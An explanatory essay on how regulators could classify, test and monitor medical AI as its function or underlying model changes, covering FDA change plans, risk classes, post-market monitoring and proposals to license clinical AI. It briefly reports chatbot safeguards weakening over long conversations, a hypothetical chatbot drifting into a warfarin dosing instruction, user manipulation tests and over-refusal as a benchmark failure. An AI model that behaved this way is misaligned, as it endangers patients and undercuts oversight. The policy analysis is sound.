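Many generative products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company develops and updates. Hall Render explains that this model can affect which questions a product refuses, how it formats its answers and which version is running, and that the device maker may have little access to information about the model.

Even a change in output format can cause a failure. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put extra formatting marks around its code. A person can ignore these marks, but they cause an error when a program runs the output as is. GPT-4 is an old model and the task was not medical, but a dosing program that automatically reads a model's output could fail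 in the same way.

No comparable case involving an authorised medical device seems to be public, which isn't surprising when so few authorised devices use generative AI.

### From information to instruction

A conversation can change a product's function within minutes. Suppose a man asks a chatbot what warfarin, a blood thinner, does. He then asks how to interpret the usual blood test, types in his own result, and asks whether to take tonight's tablet. The chatbot answers that doctors usually skip a dose at that level. It has gone from explaining a drug to giving a dosing instruction, though each answer followed naturally from the one before.

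Single-question tests will mostly miss a shift from giving information to giving instructions. If each reply independently has a 2% chance of making that shift, a conversation with 20 replies has a 33% chance of containing at least one.

The best public evidence on long conversations concerns a related problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. In the company's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. Newer models may do better, but the example shows that good behaviour at the start of a conversation is weak evidence of good behaviour later.

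### What the 737 MAX shows about reassessment

Boeing made a similar mistake before release, when it expanded a function it had already assessed. MCAS, a flight-control aid on the 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. Boeing first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it.

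Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". According to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause. In the two crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, the pilots faced a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

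An earlier warning came in 2012, when, according to a US House committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the 2016 change to the Federal Aviation Administration. Some of the agency's key certification engineers said they hadn't known about the change.

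A hazard rating applies to a function with the authority it had when it was rated. When Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far, it needed to test again what a failure would do and whether pilots could stop the movement with alarms going off. A medical program needs the same retesting when it moves from suggesting a dose to setting one.

### Which controls catch which changes

| Control | Users rely on it for more | Maker adds features | Another company updates the model | Conversation turns into instruction |
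|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change plan approved in advance | Misses it | Covers planned changes | Covers updates the maker can hold back and test | Misses it |
| New assessment at each change | Misses it unless someone reports the new use | Covers it | Covers it if the maker knows | Misses it |
| Usage logs | Can reveal it | Show who uses the feature | May show odd results afterwards | Can reveal it |
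| Notice of model updates | Misses it | Misses it | Covers announced updates | Misses it |

### Change plans approved in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get future changes approved in advance. The maker can then release each covered change without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over them in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

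A plan describes each change, sets out how the maker will test it and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* lists the types of change that suit a plan: improvements in measured performance, new inputs or compatible equipment, and certain changes to the device's use and performance.

The main restriction is that the product must keep its original intended purpose. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) makes this a basic principle. The FDA is slightly more flexible and accepts that a plan may include some changes to a product's indications (the conditions and patients it is for). Foley & Lardner point out that the agency doesn't elaborate on which changes.

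The December 2024 edition of the guidance gives an example much like the stroke list. Software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and flags suspicious images in the radiologist's queue. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the software to catch more misplaced tubes and make it work with more X-ray machines. But if the maker wants the software to flag collapsed lungs as well, the FDA requires a new submission, even if the new function is just as accurate. This makes sense for a queue, because flagging a second group of patients pushes everyone else further back.

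Even when the plan allows a change, the maker has to test it the way the plan specifies. For example, a company that retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, needs a new submission if it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan. A company that releases a significant change outside its plan without a new submission can face seizure of the product or a court order.

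Plans can also prevent a slow decline in performance. In the FDA's example of a patient monitor, the maker compares the retrained version with the original device. Suppose a stroke detector initially finds 92% of blockages, and its plan tolerates a loss of 2 percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could lower the figure to 82%. Out of 125 blockages, the software would then miss more than 20 instead of 10. If the maker always compares new versions with the original, the figure can't fall below 90%, apart from errors in the tests. IMDRF likewise wants makers to monitor the cumulative effect of their changes.

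A plan for changes covers only those the maker anticipated. It is also of little use when an outside supplier updates the model, unless the maker can keep the old version running while testing the new one.

### A new assessment at each change

IMDRF's N81 document on software risk recommends more broadly that makers revisit their account of the software and its risks whenever the software, its scope or its documentation changes. The account should cover whether the software itself, the user or the maker controls changes, and how widely those changes apply. A fault in an update for one patient can harm that patient, while the same fault in an international update can simultaneously reach every hospital that uses the software.

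Following this advice properly would include retesting assumptions about the product's users, the step that mattered for the 737 MAX. But N81 has no legal force. It also doesn't help much when doctors gradually come to rely on a tool for more, because the software and its documents stay the same and nothing prompts the maker to reassess the risk.

### Usage logs

Logs can show changes in how people use a function even when its code stays the same. A hospital with stroke software could record how soon someone opens each unflagged scan. If the stroke team used to open these scans within 10 minutes and now leaves them for two hours, doctors are probably relying too much on the absence of a flag. The log records only times and clicks, so someone still has to ask the doctors why they changed.

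Clinicians can read a sample of a chatbot's conversations and mark where it went from giving information to giving instructions. Arnold & Porter list periodic clinician review of samples among the FDA's ideas. Finding rare problems requires large samples. If one conversation in 1,000 goes wrong, a sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of including one. Patients may object to strangers reading their messages, and a maker needs their permission or another legal basis to allow it.

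### Notice of model updates

The device maker must evaluate the finished product, even if another company built the model inside it. According to Covington, the FDA has asked whether contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and respond to that company's updates. A contract might require the company to give 60 days' notice of an update and keep the old version available during that time, so that the maker can test the new version before patients use it.

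Tests run before and after an update have to be big enough to detect a change in the error rate. If an update doubles a product's error rate from 2% to 4%, a test with 200 questions would find about 4 errors before and 8 after, a difference that could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, the numbers would be about 40 and 80, which is unlikely to be chance.

The FDA is also considering voluntary files in which model developers would give it confidential information for use in reviewing devices. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It could help reviewers understand a model, but it would be a poor way to learn that the model has changed, because developers would not have to submit or update it.

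Giving notice also fails when there is no distinct update to announce. Lenz points out that US quality rules require checks after release when a design changes, but a generative product's performance may drift without one. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

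### When to reopen the class

A US maker needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. As the iRhythm case showed, the maker applies this test first and may decide that its change is minor. A new submission doesn't necessarily lead to a higher class, but it gives the FDA a chance to consider one.

In the EU, the AI Act can shift responsibility to whoever changes an AI system's purpose. If a hospital officially turned a transcription tool into a diagnostic one, and the new purpose made it high-risk, the hospital could take on the maker's duties. The rule is much harder to apply when no one decides on the change and staff get used to relying on the tool.

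More specific triggers would leave less to the maker's judgement. The Norwegian Directorate of Health reports one from the FDA, which recommends that makers consider whether adding generative AI would raise a product's risk class. The cases above suggest several others:

- The product goes to less expert users. In one FDA example, a skin-lesion tool for doctors needs a new submission before the maker can offer it to patients.
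- It goes to sicker patients, as iRhythm's monitor did.
- It detects a new condition or starts to predict one. The FDA would require a new submission for a monitor that, after retraining, could warn of a patient's decline in advance, if the maker wanted to advertise this.
- It gains authority to act, or its existing authority grows, as with MCAS.
- Logs or complaints show that many people use it outside its label.

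The last trigger needs a numerical threshold, or a maker can always say that the misuse is not yet common. For the stroke list, the maker and the regulator could agree on a new assessment if the stroke team at any hospital closed more than 1% of unflagged cases before anyone had read the scan. In the earlier example, about 810 of 1,000 scans are unflagged, so nine such cases would trigger a new assessment.

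## How requirements should rise with risk

Moving a product to a higher risk class helps patients only if the added requirements would catch the danger. In current regulatory systems, some requirements rise steeply from one class to the next, while others hardly change.

### What each step adds today

| Duty | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | A technical file in every class; class III adds a public summary of safety and performance | Quality records in every class; class II usually adds a premarket notification, class III a full application |
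| Outside review | None for ordinary class I software; sampled files in IIa and IIb; every file in III | Usually none in class I; a check of equivalence in II; a full review in III |
| Clinical evidence | A clinical evaluation in every class, often from existing data; class III normally needs a new clinical study | Rarely any in class I; mostly performance tests in II; normally clinical studies in III |
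| Monitoring | A report updated as needed in class I; a safety update at least every two years in IIa and every year in IIb and III | Complaint records in every class; class III adds regular reports and sometimes a study after approval |
| Incident reporting | Within 15 days for a serious incident, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat, in every class | Generally within 30 days for a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction, in every class |

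Incident reporting requirements are the same in every class, which makes sense because a death is just as serious when it involves a class I device. But the duty to report begins only when somebody connects the injury with the software. If stroke software misses a blockage, the hospital may blame the delay in treatment on a busy night and never report the software's error.

The US classes also separate AI products less than the table suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of which came through the notification route for moderate-risk products. Because so many products share a class, their requirements differ mainly in the special controls the FDA writes for each type.

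### Integrity levels in industrial safety

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, assigns each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. Each level has a numerical target. The target is the chance of failure when needed for a function needed no more than about once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one in frequent or constant use.

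| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers work out the level from the risk they have to remove. Suppose a tank would burst once in 10 years without protection, and the company will tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The protection has to cut the risk 500-fold, so it may fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires level 2. If the engineers add a separate relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the electronic system only has to cut the risk 50-fold, and level 1 is enough.

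The scrutiny rises as well. At level 1 an independent person can assess the work, while level 4 calls for an independent organisation.

If a missed blockage counted as a failure on demand, stroke software that misses 8% of blockages would only just meet the target for level 1. The comparison is loose because the software runs all day and a radiologist still reads every scan. But it shows how far a good medical AI product is from the reliability that industry expects of an automatic safeguard.

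The standard's numbers apply most directly to hardware that wears out at random. Ordinary software repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise, so for software the standard mostly prescribes stricter design and testing methods at each level. Medical AI may suit numerical targets better than ordinary software, because testers can run it on thousands of patients and count the errors. But the count is reliable only for similar patients, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

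The amount of testing needed also rises quickly as the acceptable error rate falls. As with the test drivers, showing that the rate of dangerous errors is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 cases without such an error. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and one below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

### Steps or a slope

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants duties to rise gradually with risk, because makers have a reason to design around abrupt thresholds. A maker near a threshold can save money by removing a useful feature or rewording the label, even if the change makes patients no safer. The Hamburg skin app's new purpose of "improving patient management" might be an example.

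The Chamber argues that the FDA's two-axis risk grid should guide how much evidence a maker needs, while existing law continues to decide the device's class and route to market. Otherwise, the grid's general description of risk could become an unofficial classification system.

The main argument for fixed lines is that they leave less room for disagreement. A company with ten employees can find out from the rule, before spending any money, whether it needs an outside assessor. If requirements rose gradually with risk instead, one reviewer might ask for 500 test cases and another for 5,000, and a large company could afford to argue. Fixed lines are also easier to enforce. A regulator can prove that a product went on sale without a required clearance, but would struggle to prove that its maker did 20% less testing than the risk warranted.

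Industrial safety has thresholds too, and engineers routinely design systems to fall below them. The tank's owners did this when they added the relief valve, and nobody objects because the valve removes risk. So the problem with medical classes may be less that the thresholds are sharp than that makers can get below them too easily. If a maker could reach a lower class only by limiting the dose its software can recommend, or by showing that doctors catch its errors, designing for the lower class would be a good thing.

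A system that combines a few fixed classes with a sliding scale seems best. The class could determine whether an outsider examines the product, and the amount of evidence required within each class could rise gradually with the estimated risk. For example, a regulator that tolerates one dangerous error in 1,000 uses could ask for about 3,000 test cases without a dangerous error, and one that tolerates one in 1,500 could ask for about 4,500. Special controls for US class II devices already allow something like this, though the FDA writes them for types of product and doesn't calculate them from a common scale.

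### What the FDA might test before release

A bigger disagreement is over when makers should provide the evidence. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about a generative AI product at launch if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards.

According to the paper, as RAPS quotes it, a generative product may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual method of testing a representative sample. The FDA is therefore considering a "competency-based" approach, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, since a foundation model can behave differently once a company has added its own instructions and limits.

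The first stage is benchmarking, which means running the product through a large set of prepared cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten things the FDA might test, in four groups:

- **Safety:** whether the product recognises an emergency, stays within its permitted subject when a user tries to manipulate it, and admits uncertainty. Refusing too often also counts as a failure.
- **Clinical skill:** whether it knows current guidelines, asks the right follow-up questions, gets doses and unit conversions right, and explains itself clearly.
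- **Consistency:** whether it gives the same advice when someone rewords the question, and works equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Acting on its own:** whether it notices when another program has returned an error, and stops for human approval before doing something irreversible.

Makers would set the pass marks in advance. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. It also recognises that public benchmarks can be misleading, because the questions may have been in a model's training data.

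The second stage is clinical confirmation, which could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the product on real inputs from past patients.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The product runs in a working clinic, but nobody caring for the patients sees its output.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the product's output on real cases, with or without knowing where it came from.
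5. **A prospective study.** Researchers follow patients as the product is used, sometimes in a randomised trial.

The first two forms can measure how often the software is wrong, but not how many of its errors people catch, because nobody acts on the output. A shadow deployment of the stroke list would count the missed strokes but wouldn't show whether radiologists become less careful with unflagged scans. If a product's safety depends on human review, its maker would need a prospective study, or an experiment in which clinicians use the product and some of its advice is wrong. Crowell & Moring note that the FDA would choose benchmarks to suit each product's use and risk. The form of confirmation should arguably depend on how much the safety case relies on people.

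Lenz thinks the five methods are reasonable and have precedents with other devices, but expects sample sizes to be difficult. She also doubts that new names for familiar kinds of testing will make things clearer. The Chamber objects to the word "competency", because passing a set of tests doesn't show that software has a doctor's general ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, with clear statements of where the product is unreliable.

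### Launching with less evidence

Innolitics argues most enthusiastically for shifting evidence-gathering to after release. A premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and the maker must pay for it before earning anything. Small companies can go bankrupt at this stage. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale and can find failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has an interest here because it builds and documents such products, but its argument is good. The FDA has noted that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how AI behaves in changing real-world conditions, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*.

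The objection to monitoring is that it finds errors only after they reach patients. Suppose a dosing chatbot makes a dangerous error in one conversation out of 2,000. A premarket test with 1,000 conversations will probably miss it, so the product passes and goes to 100 hospitals, where it has a total of 100,000 conversations a month. If clinicians read a random 1% of them, they will take two months on average to see the first error, and by then the chatbot will have made about 100.

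If the launch is small, the chatbot makes far fewer errors before someone notices. With two hospitals, 2,000 conversations a month and a clinician reading every one, the clinician finds the first error after about a month on average, when the chatbot has made it only once. If the clinician reads each answer before the patient acts on it, the error may do no harm. More uncertainty at launch therefore seems acceptable only if the maker starts with few patients and expands as evidence comes in. A full national launch is much riskier, even with a monitoring plan.

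The FDA's paper describes three kinds of monitoring. The maker could repeat the original benchmarks at intervals, ask clinicians to review samples of real conversations, and watch for signs of declining performance. Repeating the benchmarks takes little work, but it won't reveal problems they didn't detect the first time.

Lenz points out that the FDA has offered this trade before. Earlier guidance said the agency might authorise a product despite remaining questions about its effectiveness if data were gathered after release, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the proposed monitoring may require new legal powers. A regulator that accepts weaker evidence at launch must be able to enforce monitoring later, when hospitals depend on the product and withdrawing it would be unpopular.

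### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already running a pilot in which makers of digital health devices can ask it not to enforce certain requirements while they collect real-world data for a later application, as McDermott's *FDA launches TEMPO pilot* explains. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes how the programme runs alongside a Medicare scheme for chronic care. The pilot covers products for heart, kidney and metabolic disease, muscle and joint problems, and mental health.

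Some of the products use generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy in phone calls with an AI voice agent. Most such calls probably carry little risk, but a caller may be suicidal, so a mistake could be as serious as one in emergency medicine.

TEMPO could show whether makers collect useful data when they are allowed to sell first. It is less likely to show whether this arrangement is safe, because companies that volunteer for a closely watched pilot may be more careful than others, and rare harms may not appear in a small programme. The pilot would be more informative if the FDA published how many problems monitoring found, how long each took to find, and which ones an ordinary premarket review would have caught.

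### What recalls show

If premarket testing works, well-tested products should need fewer recalls. Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices with recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

This is weak evidence for testing before release. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may test less, or they may just sell more units and have more users who complain. The 43% probably overstates how early recalls happen, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late one.

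In a 2025 study in the same journal, Lin and colleagues examined 691 AI devices. Nearly half of the FDA's public summaries for these devices didn't state the study design, and only six devices had reported results from randomised trials. The researchers counted 113 recalls, mostly for software faults. Ordinary software testing should catch many of these faults, such as crashes or results attached to the wrong patient, and is a better way to find them than clinical studies.

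Recalls also miss the errors that matter most for assistive functions. A maker recalls a product when somebody can point to a defect, and software that finds 92% of strokes at launch and 85% three years later has no obvious defect on any particular day. So these studies can't settle whether the FDA should accept less premarket evidence in exchange for monitoring. A better study would compare the accuracy that makers reported before release with the accuracy that independent hospitals measured afterwards, and identify which kinds of premarket test came closest to the hospitals' results.

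### Who carries the duty

The care providers' groups that Vaidya reported on want developers to do this testing and monitoring. A developer knows how its product works and can fix it for every customer at once. Most small clinics could not test a language model themselves, and it would be wasteful for 1,000 hospitals to repeat the same tests.

The AMA wants limits on physicians' liability for AI errors and says that concern about liability makes doctors hesitate to use AI. This is somewhat at odds with the profession's insistence on keeping the final say. If the software depends on a doctor's approval to be safe, it is hard to argue that she bears no responsibility for approving a bad recommendation. But her approval shouldn't count as a safeguard if she can't realistically catch the error, and the developer should then have to meet the stricter duties that apply without that safeguard.

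Developers can reply that they don't control clinical practice, including how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift or whether a hospital uses the product on patients it wasn't meant for. The FDA seems open to dividing the work of monitoring. Arnold & Porter say the agency has asked how makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies should share it.

A sensible way to divide the duty of oversight is by who can change each link between a wrong output and an injury. The maker can reduce the error rate, test each update and design a screen that makes errors visible. The hospital can give staff time to check outputs, and it can measure how many errors they catch. Only the hospital knows what happened to the patient afterwards, so the maker can't monitor outcomes without its help. If the law puts the whole duty on one of them, the other has less reason to do its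 part.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

Some hospitals develop the AI they use. Gottlieb, the former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices. The three experts RAPS interviewed support the plan.

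There is a good case for treating models that hospitals build themselves differently. A hospital that builds a sepsis model from its own records can test it on the patients it will serve, track their outcomes and switch the model off the same day a problem appears. If the hospital needed FDA clearance for every revision, it might keep using an older version it knows is worse.

But the hospital would be judging its own work. Its researchers may want to publish a success, and its managers may have promised savings. The model may also fail elsewhere if the hospital shares it with a partner. EU device law already has an exemption of this kind. A health institution can make and use its own device without a notified body if it documents the device, reviews experience with it, and shows that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It generally may not transfer the device to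 another organisation. This restriction on transfer would be worth copying, because the argument for lighter rules depends mostly on the model staying where its builders can watch it.

### Licensing software like a doctor

The most radical proposal would license clinical AI somewhat as states license doctors. In 2025, Bressman and colleagues suggested licensing it like an advanced practitioner, such as a nurse practitioner, and supervising some tasks more closely than others. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel developed the idea in *JAMA* in April 2026 for systems that plan and act without a person supervising each step.

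Bergman described to Penn LDI how licensing an AI would work in a rural clinic that has lost most of its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in the clinic, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. If it did well, it would get a licence for a defined range of tasks in that setting, which might include taking histories and recommending next steps, but not prescribing without a clinician. The licence would last a year or two and depend on continued monitoring.

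Congress would create a new office in the federal health department to run the system, funded by developers' fees. Its certificates would bind the states, which could still make rules on supervision and which tasks are permitted. The clinic's duties would include testing the AI on its own patients and reporting injuries.

Licensing is attractive because a licence covers a role in a particular place, where most of the risk arises. Device clearance works well for a program that does one thing, but less well for a system that might discuss a rash, a blood test and a prescription in the same visit. Licensing could also bring care to people who now have none. A patient who waits weeks for an appointment may be better off with a licensed AI that makes some mistakes.

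The first legal objection concerns who has authority. States regulate the practice of medicine, and federal law regulates devices. Utah and the company Doctronic argue that a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions falls under state authority. Penn LDI's *U.S. AI Boom Could Cause Health Care Costs to Soar* calls this position unsettled at best, because a bill pending in Congress would change federal law to allow AI prescribing with state approval, which suggests that current law may not allow it. Some lawyers also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Bergman and colleagues' plan would largely solve this problem, but only if Congress passed it.

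Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026), signed by 11 organisations, objects to comparing AI with doctors, because software has no livelihood to lose, has no professional duties to the patient and cannot explain itself to a disciplinary board. The signatories warn that patients may struggle to get the records that would show who was responsible. They want a licensed clinician to remain accountable for every diagnosis and prescription, and they want records of when clinicians overrule the AI. They also warn that supervision tends to weaken over time, because some pilots start with a doctor reviewing early cases and then let the AI act alone.

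Those early reviews are stronger evidence when there are more of them. Under the Utah pilot's original terms, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. If all 250 were correct, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. That rate may be tolerable for a skin cream, but it is too high for a blood thinner.

Exams are weaker evidence of competence for software than for people. An exam tests a small part of what a doctor needs to know, and works because people who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can nearly always also tell when a patient looks ill. Software can answer those questions correctly and still fail to recognize that a patient looks ill. The supervised period is supposed to reveal such failures, so it matters more than the exam.

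A licensed model also differs from a doctor in scale. Its mistake about a drug would appear in every clinic that uses it, while a doctor's would affect only her own patients. Matching the median doctor may therefore be too low a standard, even if the average patient does equally well. Suspending the licence would take care away from all those clinics at once, which could make regulators hesitate. The licence also has to specify a version because, unlike a doctor, the software can change overnight with an update.

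It is also unclear who would license AI well. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, call the idea a clever thought experiment and like its flexibility. But they expect some central regulation to remain necessary, consider liability unresolved, and doubt that medical boards' methods would carry over to AI. The boards' national federation set up a working group on AI only in May 2026 (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Some doctors would rather prevent AI licensing altogether. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a draft members submitted in March, calls for model legislation to prohibit the federation from enabling independent licences for AI "providers".

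A licensing law's voting rules could also weaken it. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state law from the Cicero Institute think tank, would create a board of technologists and clinicians, with separate licences for AI that informs and AI that acts autonomously. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds majority of the board. On a nine-member board, four members could block a restriction that the other five thought patients needed.

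For now, licensing looks most useful as an addition to device law for systems that act alone. Its supervised period, limited scope and expiry date are good ideas, and a regulator could attach them to a device authorisation without calling the software a practitioner.

### One tool in four versions

Warfarin doses depend on regular blood tests. Too much of the drug can cause a fatal bleed, and too little can allow a stroke. A tool that advises on doses could have four versions. The first displays a published dosing guide. The second reads a patient's test result and suggests a dose. The third writes the order and waits for a doctor to approve it. The fourth changes the dose and tells the patient.

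No side has published a list of duties for such a tool, so the entries below are inferences from each side's reasoning. The sides differ least over the dosing guide. The order awaiting approval is the hardest case because it is nearly as safe as the suggestion if doctors check each order, but nearly as dangerous as automatic adjustment if they approve every order without checking.

| Side | Reference text | Patient-specific suggestion | Order awaiting approval | Automatic adjustment |
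|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classes | No device duties | Middle class, with an outside audit | Middle class, because a doctor decides | Top class, with a full outside review |
| Sliding scale | Check the text against its source | Tests sized to the harm of a wrong dose | The same tests, plus a measured catch rate | The largest tests, with no credit for human review |
| Evidence before release | Proofreading by a pharmacist | Tests on past patients | A study in which doctors review some wrong orders | A randomised trial |
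| Monitoring after release | Correct reported mistakes | Benchmarks, then review of sampled advice | Shadow deployment, then logs of approvals and refusals | A launch in a few clinics, with every dose reviewed at first |
| Developer responsible | Keep the text current | Publish error rates and retest after updates | Design a screen that exposes errors, and track refusals | Accept liability for wrong doses |
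| Separate rules for hospital-built models | Approve the text locally | Test on the hospital's own patients | Give doctors time to check, and audit their approvals | Follow every patient, and don't share the model |
| Licensing | No licence | No licence while a doctor prescribes | Perhaps a licence for supervised work | Exams, a supervised period and a renewable licence |
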